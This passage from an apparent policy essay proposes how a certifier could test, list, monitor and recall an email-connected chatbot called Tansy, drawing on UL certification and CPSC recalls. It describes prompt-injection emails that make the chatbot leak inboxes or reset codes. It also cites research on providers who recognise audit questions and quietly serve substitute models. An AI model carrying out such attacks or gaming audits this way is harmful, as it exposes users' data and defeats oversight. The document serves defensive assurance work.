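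Such a status would keep changing by chance. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would suspend an unchanged chatbot about 18 times a year. Constant testing would also give the company more chances to learn the attacks in the bank, making them less useful as tests. The tests would not show whether staff were reading conversations, and they would find a bad update only after users had it. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the GPT-4o problem, even with feedback from a huge number of people.

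Some of these problems have technical fixes. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days before suspending the listing would cut false suspensions to about one a year, if each day's result were independent. The certifier could keep half its attacks in reserve. Shoppers won't check the listing's status every morning, but an email provider's computers could check it every hour and pause Tansy's access to inboxes when it changed.

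Testing the running product can't stop a bad version from reaching users, so continuous testing works better as a way to detect problems than as the basis for a listing. It can also help the certifier notice changes that the company didn't announce.

The most workable scheme combines parts of each proposal. The certifier lists a tested version, and the listing remains valid after a few small changes specified in a change plan. Any other change that might weaken security or privacy goes back to the certifier before release, and continuous tests run in the background in case someone misjudges a change.

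### Which changes to Tansy are material

A material change is one large enough that the certifier must test again before the listing continues. The European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, suggests some useful questions for sorting software updates. CERRE lists them. They include whether the update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Applied to Tansy, they might produce these rules:

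| Change | Material? | What the certifier repeats | Results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model; routing to a model outside the scope statement | Always | Attack bank, expert attacks, memory, ordinary use, questions about privacy | Account security, deletion and staff access, unless a different company now receives the data |
| New connector, or wider permissions for an old one | Always | All tests that involve the connector, alone and together with the others; its data flows | Account passwords; retention of other data |
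| System prompt or filter, within the change plan | Only if results exceed the plan's limits | Attack bank, overnight, and ordinary use | Everything else |
| System prompt or filter, outside the plan | Always | Attack bank, ordinary use, a short expert attack | Tests of ordinary software |
| Approval screen, database permissions or deletion code | Always | Tests of the control that changed | Tests of the model |
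| Spelling, colours, layout of unrelated screens | No | Nothing | Everything |

The first row is "Always" because a new model that is better overall can still be worse at one thing. This will annoy companies, since many new models are better, but the certifier can keep most of its privacy results.

If Fellgate wants to try an untested version on 1% of its users, it should ask for their consent and hide the mark, as it would for other experiments.

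### From 12 successes to 27

Attackers succeeded against Tansy 12 times in 3,000 tries, which was too many for a limit of 0.5%. Suppose the certifier has since switched to harder attacks and raised the limit to 1.5%, because its reference chatbot fails three times as often against them. Release 7.2 also has 12 successful attacks against it in the harder test. The top of its confidence interval is 0.70%, so it passes and gets the listing. Fellgate then proposes release 7.3, which uses the developer's new model, and attackers succeed 27 times in 3,000 tries.

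According to the table, the new model is a material change whatever its score, but the score affects how worried the certifier should be. The certifier can also use the score to judge a smaller change, such as a prompt edit, that produced the same result.

The first check is whether luck could explain the rise. The two tests together had 39 successes in 6,000 tries, or 0.65%. If both versions had that rate, the difference between two such tests would have a standard error of √(0.0065 × 0.9935 × 2/3,000), or about 0.21 percentage points. The actual difference is 0.5 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time.

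So the rise is probably real, but the new version's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.4 times the old one. If each of Tansy's ten thousand users receives one malicious email a year, the measured rates imply 90 hijacked chatbots a year, up from 40.

As in the first test, repeated tries of the same attack aren't independent. If the repetition doubled the variance, *z* would fall to about 1.7 and luck would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The tester should therefore look at individual attacks. All 15 extra successes might come from two attacks that never worked before and now work seven and eight times in ten. Luck would be a more plausible explanation if 15 different attacks had each succeeded one more time.

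Release 7.3 still meets the standard, because the top of its interval is 1.31% and the limit is 1.5%. Fellgate would surely say that a product that passes should keep its listing. But the published report also states how long the old model held out against experts, and successes on the bank have doubled, which is a good reason to doubt that the new model would hold out as long. The certifier should treat a rise like this as material even if the only change was a sentence in the system prompt.

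Statistical significance should not be the rule, though. Suppose three successive versions, separated by small updates, produce 12, 20 and 28 successes. Neither increase is significant, with *z* at about 1.4 and then 1.2, so Fellgate could release both updates. But the total increase, from 12 to 28, is significant, with *z* at about 2.5. Japan's rule would catch this because the certifier would compare each update with the version it originally tested.

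A better rule for the change plan would make Fellgate show that any harm is small. The plan could require the top of the 95% interval for the increase to stay below half a percentage point. With a baseline of 12 successes, an update could then have at most 16. Even if an update changed nothing and Tansy's true rate stayed at 0.4%, it would exceed 16 about one time in ten. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm only sends the update to the certifier.

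### What to test again

For release 7.3, the certifier should start by running the old and new versions on the same day, because the software that grades the answers may have changed since the first test, or the invented web pages may have gone offline. If a second full run showed the same gap, the combined *z* would be about 3.4, and luck would no longer be a serious explanation. Fellgate and the model's developer both have to keep the old version available for this.

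Next, the experts should try new attacks on the new model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks that worked on one generation of Gemma also worked on another. Dziemian and colleagues found much more overlap for attacks that had beaten the strongest models, so the overlap depends on which attacks are tested. But old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. A fall from 12 successes to three would therefore be weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, and a rise to 27 would be more worrying.

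The certifier should also repeat the other tests in the first row of the table.

### Who waits

Suppose the new tests take two weeks. Somebody has to bear that delay, and it should depend on what the update is for.

Release 7.3 costs less to run and produces better summaries. If Fellgate holds it back, users keep a version that the certifier has tested and lose very little, while Fellgate loses two weeks of savings. Fellgate chose to make the change, so it should wait. If it is unwilling to wait, it can release the new version without the mark, and email providers can decide whether to keep giving it access to inboxes.

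An urgent repair is different, because users are in danger until they get it. Under the European Commission's Common Criteria rules (2025), a developer can release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it, if the original certification covered the developer's procedure for patches. The developer must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days.

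Fellgate should have the same right, but "urgent" should be defined narrowly so that the company can't include a new model in the repair. It could also often return to the previous version, as OpenAI did, since that version already has test results. That wouldn't work if the old version had the same flaw.

The hardest case is when the developer announces that it will switch off the old model in, say, ten days. Fellgate would then have to use an untested model or shut Tansy down. The listing contract should require the developer to keep a listed model running for perhaps 60 days after it announces a replacement. A large developer may not agree to that for one small customer, but it might for 50, especially if all 50 would otherwise lose access to their users' inboxes on the same day. The developer should also pay for the shared tests of the new model, because its decision made them necessary.

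Certifiers cause delays too, so they need a deadline. If the certifier hasn't finished reviewing an update after two weeks, the common fund could pay for a second team. Approving the update automatically would be simpler, but it would reward any company that overwhelmed the certifier with changes.

### What the certificate can say

A certifier can honestly certify a version, on a date, with a rule for what happens next. The entry for the new release might say:

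> Tansy 7.3 met the standard in January 2027, with the features and settings in its scope statement. Fellgate may make the small changes listed in its change plan. For any other change that could weaken security or privacy, this listing continues only after we test the new version. The exception is an urgent repair, which we test after release.

The public entry should also give the number of the release now in use and list the tests the certifier repeated for it. If Fellgate has just released an urgent repair, the entry should show that testing is still under way. Phrases such as "continuously certified" should not be allowed, since they suggest that someone has fully tested whatever version the user currently has open.

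The listing needs the date even if Fellgate never changes anything. CCDB says that accepting a minor change gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. Common Criteria has a separate procedure for that, called re-assessment, in which a laboratory tries current attacks on the unchanged product. Under the European Commission's rules, a product that passes keeps its certificate or gets a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate but may issue another with a different scope.

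## Checking listed chatbots between full tests

The entry for Tansy 7.3 is accurate on the day the certifier publishes it. A month later, its accuracy depends on whether Fellgate has reported every change, including any that its model supplier did not tell it about. The certifier therefore needs its own evidence of what users are getting. UL collects such evidence in factories through its Follow-Up Services programme.

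### How UL checks a factory

Inspections are based on the Follow-Up Services Procedure, the document that describes how the tested toaster is built. UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, explains that the procedure also lists the factories that may apply the mark and the tests they must run. UL arranges with the manufacturer to carry out the first inspection during the first production run, and the factory may not ship marked products until it passes.

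Later visits are normally unannounced, and a factory that makes electrical appliances usually gets at least four a year. During working hours, the factory must immediately let the inspector into any area where it makes or stores certified goods. Under UL Solutions' surveillance rules, the inspector picks random samples from goods that carry the mark or are about to receive it. The factory takes the samples apart, and the inspector compares their construction, parts and markings with the procedure.

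Other companies make many of a toaster's parts. According to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*, inspectors check the markings on components and the records of where they came from. If another factory makes the circuit boards, UL can inspect them there. The inspector also reads the toaster factory's test records and confirms that it has calibrated its instruments within the past year.

For some products, the inspector chooses and tags samples for UL's laboratory, but the factory normally packs and posts them. Occasionally UL takes samples from the open market instead, so the factory has no chance to prepare them.

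These checks work because the inspector examines one of the toasters that customers will buy. An inspector who visited Fellgate couldn't examine Tansy this way, because it runs in rented data centres and its model runs on the developer's machines. The inspector could check the fingerprint of a model file on one of those machines, but a match wouldn't prove that customers' requests go to that machine. An untested version could also be introduced and withdrawn between quarterly visits.

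A certifier can buy access to Tansy at any time for the price of a subscription. Open-market purchases, which UL makes only occasionally, should therefore be the main check on a listed chatbot.

| UL's check | Counterpart for Tansy |
|---|---|
| Procedure describing the tested product | Scope statement, with a fingerprint of each component |
| Inspection of the first production run | Tests from ordinary accounts on the day a listed release goes public |
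| Unannounced visits, random samples, open-market purchases | Tests at random times from accounts that Fellgate can't identify |
| Component markings and tracing records | Signed version records from Fellgate and the model's developer |
| Manufacturer submits changes before using them | Change notices, which the certifier compares with its test results |

### Accounts that look like anyone's

Testing through ordinary accounts is useful even if nobody is cheating, because researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which leaves out much of what the app adds. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and through the app. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface, and adding system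 prompts that had circulated publicly didn't close the gap. The researchers couldn't rule out that the companies were running slightly different models behind the two, but a certifier would want to know about that too.

A certifier can't simply test the programming interface and apply a correction, because the difference between the interface and the app doesn't always go in the same direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, run to see how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial users. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly less through the interface than in the app.

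Both teams used new accounts. Wang and colleagues opened 11, started a fresh browser for each trial and asked no more than 150 questions in three hours. They also sent everything from the same network, which made the comparison fairer but would make a certifier's accounts easy to spot. To avoid detection, the certifier would need different payment cards, phone numbers and networks for its accounts. It should open the accounts months in advance and use them between tests for ordinary questions, such as recipes and holiday plans. It could also pay existing customers to run some of the tests.

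The number of accounts the certifier needs depends on how the company rolls out its changes. If Fellgate gave an untested version to 10% of its users, a certifier with 29 accounts would have a 95% chance of receiving it on at least one. At 1%, the certifier would need about 300. At $20 a month each, 30 accounts would cost $7,200 a year and 300 would cost $72,000, so the smaller number is more realistic for a company of Fellgate's size. If Fellgate assigned versions at random to each message instead of each user, a few heavily used accounts would be enough.

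Wang and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their apps, even for research. The listing contract should therefore require Fellgate to allow covert accounts without being told which ones they are. UL's contracts likewise require manufacturers to accept unannounced visits.

The certifier should run two sets of tests from these accounts. One set should stay the same so that results can be compared from month to month. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise familiar test questions and send them to the proper model, while sending all other questions to a cheaper one. The second set should therefore be secret and new each quarter.

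Suppose attacks from the fixed set keep succeeding 0.4% of the time, while new attacks from the secret set succeed 2% of the time. Either the new attacks are harder or Tansy has been tuned to the old ones. The certifier can then run both sets on a stored copy of the listed version. If the copy resists the new attacks much better than the public product does, the public product has probably changed. Fellgate might see the attacks during this comparison, so the certifier should finish its covert tests first.

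### Noticing that the model has changed

A change to the model may not affect the attack results for some time, but it usually changes the wording of ordinary answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that uses this. The tester collects an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference copy of the model, then does the same with the service under test. If both are the same model with the same settings, answers should be as similar between the two sets as within each set.

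To measure the resemblance, *k*, between two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same word fragment. The distance between the reference and the service is then:

*D* = (average *k* within the reference) + (average *k* within the service) − 2 × (average *k* between them)

If nothing has changed, *D* should be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service fails.

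With this number of answers, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less precisely. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues also found that training a model on computer code changed how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia. A certifier can therefore detect some changes without guessing what the company changed. For Tansy, the reference would be a set of answers collected during the full test.

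Later methods are much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to word fragments that could begin its answer. They estimate that checking one service hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Such tracking could have helped settle whether the August 2024 version of GPT-4o really changed in June 2026.

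Most services don't reveal these probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs only the text. They set the randomness of the answers to its minimum. Most prompts then always produce the same first word, but a few leave two words almost tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They checked up to five such prompts a day on each of 53 services, three times per prompt. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

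Neither of these cheaper tests would work through Tansy's app, which doesn't show probabilities or let users turn off randomness. The listing contract could give the certifier a special interface with both features, but Fellgate would know which requests came from the certifier. The certifier should use the special interface for sensitive hourly checks and run Gao's test through its covert accounts, perhaps once a week. If Fellgate served a clean copy through the special interface, only the weekly test could detect that users were getting a different one.

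### False alarms and evasion

Honest companies make changes that affect the wording of answers without affecting safety, such as buying new chips, updating the software that runs the model, or putting today's date in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues turned off randomness and compared commercial services with their own copies of the same models. Over 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

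Chance also causes false alarms, but repeating the test rules out most of them. It doesn't rule out false alarms caused by new chips, because the difference in the answers is real and will show up again.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how hard it is to allow for honest differences. It first adjusts for an overall shift in how predictable the answers are, such as one caused by a different randomness setting, and then counts the individual answers that still look unlike the claimed model's. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest services tested at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but in one case it never did. An adapted version of Gao's test, set to tolerate the same differences, missed the 10% substitution every time in the comparisons.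 *API-TAIL* also needs a copy of the model, so Tansy's developer would have to let the certifier use one.

A dishonest company can exploit this by changing only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a quantized copy of the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. It excludes changes to settings such as how long the model reasons, because a reseller can't profit from them under the usual pricing. A certifier would still need to check for these changes, since a model that reasons less might be easier to trick.

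Providers can also make testing harder, whatever their motive. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 word fragments of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through the marketplace OpenRouter, although the tracking method needs only one.

For these reasons, a pass is weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model. A failure doesn't show that the chatbot has become less safe, but it is a reason for the certifier to look for an explanation and run the attack bank again.

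### Version records

If Tansy's answers shift, the certifier should first check Fellgate's own records. Whenever Fellgate changes Tansy, its release software should record the time and the new fingerprint of each component, sign the record electronically and send it to the certifier. Each record should also contain a fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can later delete an entry unnoticed. The model's developer should do the same. If the answers shifted on Tuesday and the records show a permitted change that day, there may be little to investigate, but if they show no change, Fellgate needs to explain the shift.

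A signature proves that Fellgate issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be false, because a company can be wrong about its own product. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) report that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A record of approved versions could have shown no problem during those weeks.

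Special hardware could tie the records more closely to the running product. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that can produce signed evidence of which software and model it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model inside one, which slowed text generation by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. This is the strongest available evidence of which model a server is using, but the developer has to install the hardware and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tansy's app would also need to check the evidence before sending a conversation, since Fellgate could otherwise run one server that passes the check and send most users elsewhere.

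### Reports from outsiders

The certifier will never think of every attack. Outside researchers found EchoLeak and have also found serious privacy flaws. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

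Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it time to repair the flaw and then publishes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this practice to AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for researchers, and company programmes that accept a broad range of reports and protect good-faith testers from legal action. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports on, because a flaw in one company's model may affect many others.

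A certifier is well placed to run that system. Suppose a researcher finds an email that makes Tansy leak part of an inbox. She would send the certifier the email, the release number, how many times she tried the email, and how many times it worked. The certifier needs both counts to know how many times to try it before dismissing her report. If the fault was in the rented model, the certifier could warn every listed company that used that model. The researcher could publish after 90 days, or sooner if criminals were already using the attack.

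To get its listing, Fellgate should publish a safe harbour for researchers who attack only accounts they control, who stop if they come across someone else's data and who allow time for a repair. The model's developer needs to make the same promise, because Fellgate's wouldn't prevent it from banning a researcher for the same test. Neither promise would bind prosecutors, so only legislators can protect researchers from prosecution.

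Fellgate should also have to report actual breaches to the certifier, perhaps within three days of learning about them. There is a precedent in UL Solutions' surveillance of workplace products, which under an OSHA directive includes a yearly check that manufacturers have procedures for tracking defects, claims and complaints. A certifier could test Fellgate's procedure by using a covert account to complain about an invented leak, then checking whether the complaint appears in the log that Fellgate hands over. The certifier shouldn't rank companies by how many incidents they report, because those that search hardest for incidents would look worst.

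### False marks

None of these checks catches a company that copies the mark without ever applying for a listing. Sellers have put false UL marks on e-bikes, and UL's factory inspectors visit only manufacturers that have signed up. New York shops may not sell uncertified e-bikes, so a fake sticker can gain a seller the full price of a bike. Sellers can also make misleading claims about a real mark, such as advertising a whole bike as UL certified when only its battery is.

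UL makes its labels harder to copy by controlling who supplies them. For some products, manufacturers typically have to buy labels from UL or an authorised supplier, and they need permission to send loose labels elsewhere. UL also lists everything it certifies in a public directory, Product iQ, where a shopper can look up the company and model and see whether UL has certified the whole bike or only a part. If a counterfeiter copies a genuine file number onto a label, the directory will still show which company and product the number belongs to.

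Anyone can copy a digital badge, so Tansy's badge should link to its entry in the certifier's register. The entry should show the current release, the scope statement and whether the listing is still valid. It should also give Tansy's official web address and its apps' ID numbers, so that people can tell if a fake called "Tansy Pro" has linked its badge to the real Tansy's entry.

Most people will never click on the badge, and a careful fraudster could build a fake register for those who do. An email provider can instead look up the app's identification number in the real register. The certifier can also search the app stores for its mark every week and compare the results with the register, which is much easier than visiting shops to check physical products.

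## Withdrawing a listing and recalling a chatbot

A genuine mark can become misleading too. Suppose the certifier's covert tests show that Tansy has started leaking email. The certifier can withdraw the listing, which ends Fellgate's right to show the mark, but it can't switch the chatbot off because it doesn't run Tansy's servers. A recall stops people from using a dangerous product and repairs, replaces or refunds it. That depends on Fellgate or on a public authority that can give Fellgate orders.

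Withdrawing a listing and recalling a product can each happen without the other. If UL withdraws a toaster's listing, the toasters already in people's kitchens keep working and still have the mark on the bottom. A company can also recall a product that never had a mark.

### UL's variation notices

When a UL field representative finds a marked product that doesn't match its Follow-Up Services Procedure, the standard or another UL requirement, the representative records the problem in a variation notice. Using a cheaper thermostat in a toaster is enough to trigger a notice, even if the toaster works perfectly. The manufacturer can then modify the products until they comply, remove or obliterate the UL markings, or ask UL to accept the changed construction temporarily. In the last case, UL decides whether the factory may keep shipping for a limited period. To use the new thermostat permanently,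 the company that holds the certification has to get the procedure changed.

UL also wants the manufacturer to find the cause. If the purchasing department ordered the wrong thermostat, correcting one batch won't prevent the same mistake in the next order. A UL representative reviews the proposed action before closing the notice, though UL doesn't require a formal written plan. The manufacturer can then improve its purchasing and keep the mark.

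If the manufacturer doesn't fix the problem, the certifier has to take further action. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, describes four responses: continuing the certification under conditions such as extra inspections, narrowing its scope, suspending it, or withdrawing it. Under UL Solutions' *Follow up Service Terms* (2024), use of the mark includes making, selling, shipping and promoting a marked product, so losing the mark affects all of these activities.

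UL's online directory has another status that would suit chatbots. UL labels a certain kind of product "Sleeping" if it has received no sample for follow-up testing in four years, and the manufacturer can't ship the product as certified until it sends one. Tansy's entry should change to a similar status much sooner, perhaps after a week without version records from Fellgate.

UL's three options need some adjustment for Tansy. Fellgate could repair the chatbot or hide the mark, but temporary acceptance makes sense only for an unreported change that turns out to be harmless. More importantly, a variation notice mostly applies to goods on their way to customers. All of Tansy's customers are already using a faulty release, so hiding the mark while leaving the email connector on would protect hardly anyone.

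### How an American recall works

A US recall usually starts with the company. A business that learns of a possible serious hazard in its product must tell the CPSC within 24 hours. If it isn't sure what the information means, it can generally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies to importers, distributors and retailers as well as manufacturers (CPSC, *Recall Handbook*, 1999).

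CPSC staff then consider how severe an injury could be, how likely it is and how many units are in circulation. Most companies agree to a voluntary recall and negotiate the remedy and the wording of the announcement. A company ready to start within 20 working days can use a fast track, in which the staff make no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. If a company refuses, the commission can order a recall, but only after a hearing, which can take years.

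After a recall is announced, the company is supposed to report its progress to the CPSC every month. GAO examined recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61% of firms had submitted more than three quarters of their reports. The CPSC had no central system for tracking which firms had missed reports.

Recalls correct a smaller share of the products already in people's homes than of those still in shops. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 cases, but that includes unsold stock, which retailers can take off the shelf. Kids In Danger's *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024) gives separate figures for children's products. On average, companies corrected 46% of all recalled units, but only 22% of those that consumers already had. These averages cover only 34 recalls, because most of the reports the group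 requested on 96 recalls were missing or incomplete.

Recalls seem to work much better when companies contact buyers directly. Registria (2018), which has an interest in the matter because it sells product registration services, quotes CPSC figures showing a correction rate of 6% when companies only issued a press release and 50% when they contacted buyers by post, phone or email. Differences between the products probably explain part of that gap. A company is more likely to have the address of someone who bought a $900 treadmill than of someone who bought a $9 toy, and the treadmill's owner has more reason to want the refund.

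These rates also miss people who respond in other ways, such as the many who throw a cheap product away instead of asking for a refund. GAO points out that the CPSC's only measure of success counts them as failures. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, CPSC estimated that about 25% of the people thought to be using the products had contacted the company. Even on a generous reading, a recalled toaster has a good chance of staying in use for years.

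The agency has also lost most of its commissioners. President Trump dismissed three of the five in May 2025, and after another left in August, only one remained. Staff could still negotiate voluntary recalls, but a company that wants to resist now has less to fear. The CPSC would be an awkward choice for chatbots anyway, since its job is to prevent physical injury. A leaked inbox is closer to the FTC's work, but while the FTC can sue companies that break their privacy promises, it has no comparable recall process.

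### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

If a circuit breaker fails to cut the current when a circuit draws too much, the wires inside the wall can overheat and start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric sold a popular line of breakers for American homes, called Stab-Lok, that carried UL's mark. In 1982 its parent company, Reliance Electric, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval "through the use of deceptive and improper practices", according to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud in testing and labelling the breakers, according to InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024).

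Federal Pacific lost its UL listings, but that did not fix or remove the breakers already in people's walls. According to *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a timeline reproduced on an electricians' forum, the company offered in February 1981 to replace or modify some breakers, mostly commercial and industrial models, but offered nothing for homes.

The CPSC investigated for two years and paid for laboratory tests. The engineer Jesse Aronstein's final report to the agency is dated 30 December 1982, and its failure rates appear in Friedman's *Federal Pacific Stab Lok Breakers*. On 3 March 1983, in *Commission Closes Investigation Of FPE Circuit Breakers*, CPSC (1983) announced that it was closing the case because its data didn't establish that the breakers posed a serious risk. The agency explained that some breakers in homes might fail UL's calibration tests, but that finding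 out whether this endangered anyone would cost several million dollars. Its whole budget that year was $34 million.

So a product could fail the certifier's test without the regulator having enough evidence to recall it. This is reasonable in principle, because the certifier checks whether a product meets a standard, while the regulator has to show a hazard. But it left homeowners with breakers that had lost their listing and no offer of a replacement. Legal Reader reported in 2018 that millions of homes still had them.

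The announcement caused trouble for decades because readers could easily take "case closed" to mean "safe". In 2011 the CPSC added a note asking electricians, homeowners and estate agents to interpret the announcement carefully, since the agency had never decided whether the breakers were safe. A chatbot register should avoid the same ambiguity. If the certifier runs out of money or evidence before settling a complaint about Tansy, the entry should say that the investigation ended without a conclusion.

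Federal Pacific also shows why deception needs a harsher response than an honest fault. A company that has falsified one test may have falsified others. If Fellgate gave the tester a doctored access log, the certifier should suspend all of Fellgate's listings and repeat every test that relied on the company's records.

### Half a million hoverboards

Hoverboards had no suitable safety standard when the fires began, so there was no listing to withdraw. In February 2016 the CPSC warned that boards on sale had to meet the new UL 2272 standard, but it did not issue a recall, as Retail Dive notes.

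CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) announced the recall of about 501,000 boards on 6 July. By then the agency had investigated more than 60 fires in more than 20 states, with over $2 million in property damage, according to its *Chairman's Hoverboard Press Statement* (2016).

More than half of the boards came from Swagway. CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self Balancing Scooters Hoverboards* (2016) told owners of about 267,000 Swagway X1s to stop using them and return them for a repair or a credit towards a model certified to UL 2272. The new standard was thus part of the remedy, since owners could exchange their boards for something safer. Fox News advised shoppers to look for the UL logo but warned that even the logo might not be a guarantee.

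CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), the notice for about 70,000 Powerboards, now states at the top that the firm has gone out of business and the remedy is no longer available to owners. A small chatbot company could also easily fail after a serious leak, so a listing should require it to buy insurance or set money aside in advance.

### Severity levels for a chatbot recall

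In a chatbot recall, the company can act before anyone has established what went wrong. Switching off Tansy's email connector for an afternoon is a small inconvenience, and Fellgate can switch it back on. The listing contract should therefore require Fellgate to take certain actions within fixed times, depending on how serious the problem is.

| Level | Example | What Fellgate must do | What happens to the listing |
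|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: a flaw exposes private data or lets strangers act for users, and attackers are using it or could easily copy it | Someone posts an email online that makes Tansy leak inboxes | Switch off the feature within 4 hours; notify users within 24 hours | The certifier suspends it immediately |
| Serious: the same kind of flaw, with no sign that attackers know about it | A researcher reports such an email privately | Repair the flaw or switch off the feature within 3 days; notify users within 7 days | The certifier suspends it if Fellgate misses the deadline |
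| Limited: Tansy breaks one of its claims, but serious harm is unlikely | Deleted conversations stay in working systems for 40 days instead of 30 | Repair it within 30 days | It stays valid, with a public note |

The gap between the first two levels depends on how easily others can use the attack. Publishing a suspension while a flaw is still secret would tell attackers where to look, so in serious cases the certifier should say nothing publicly for up to three days. During that time, the chatbot keeps its mark despite a known flaw. The certifier could reduce the danger by confidentially warning the email providers, which can watch for the attack or cut off Tansy's access.

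The deadline is four hours because attacks on a popular chatbot spread quickly. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 1% of whom ask it about their email in any given hour, and criminals have emailed every user an attack that works 60% of the time. The attack could hijack 60,000 users' chatbots an hour, or 240,000 before the deadline. For the same reason, Fellgate should report an attack that is still under way within 24 hours, the same deadline a toaster company has for reporting a hazard to the CPSC. The three days suggested for reporting breaches are enough only when the breach is over.

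A duty officer at the certifier should always be available to set the level and suspend the listing for up to 72 hours. Extending the suspension or withdrawing the listing should require a vote by three people who didn't find the flaw. Fellgate shouldn't wait for any of them if it can see that its users are losing data.

### From a researcher's email to a repair

Suppose a researcher writes to the certifier at nine on a Tuesday morning. She has found an email on a criminal forum that made Tansy leak password-reset codes in three of ten tries. The certifier tries it 20 times in its own test inboxes, and it works seven times. If it had failed all 20 times, that would have meant she had made a mistake or Fellgate had just changed something, because an attack with a 30% success rate has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 20 times in a row. The duty officer rates the flaw critical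 and phones Fellgate at ten.

Fellgate has until two o'clock. It should first switch off the whole connector, then restore parts of it as the testers clear them. Users can still ask Tansy for recipes while the connector is off. The leak needs Tansy to read an email and then open a web address, so blocking only the second step would preserve most of the feature, but nobody yet knows whether the attack can send data out another way.

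This works only if the switch exists and somebody on duty knows how to use it. During the full test, the certifier should choose a connector, ask Fellgate to turn it off, and time how long the connector takes to stop working for ordinary accounts.

The switch protects every user at once, even those who never read a recall notice, unless part of the flaw is in the app on their phones. This is common, as when an app loads web addresses without asking the user. Some users won't have installed the update, so Fellgate's servers should refuse connections from the old version.

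### What a rollback leaves behind

Fellgate might then return to release 7.2. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the limit for a critical flaw is four hours, so a rollback will usually follow the switch-off instead of replacing it.

An older version may also lack repairs that Fellgate has made since. If release 7.2 had a flaw that leaked memories, and 7.3 fixed it, going back to 7.2 would stop the newer leak but bring back the old one. Fellgate should keep a copy of every attack it has patched against, and the certifier should run all of them against the old version before users get it. Keeping the model separate from the ordinary software around it would let Fellgate restore the old model and keep the latest connector, but the certifier would have to test that combination because nobody has used it before.

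Some damage remains after Tansy is switched off or rolled back to an older version. An attacker may have planted a false memory, which the older version will also rely on. If the attacker has stolen the keys that Tansy uses to open people's inboxes, the attacker can use them without Tansy. Fellgate should therefore cancel every key that the flaw could have exposed and ask users to link their email again. It should also set aside any memories that Tansy stored after reading an email during the affected period, and let users decide which to keep.

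Nothing can undo a data leak. The owner of a faulty toaster can remove the danger by no longer using it, but if a woman's messages about her divorce are already on a stranger's computer, she is no safer after Fellgate repairs Tansy.

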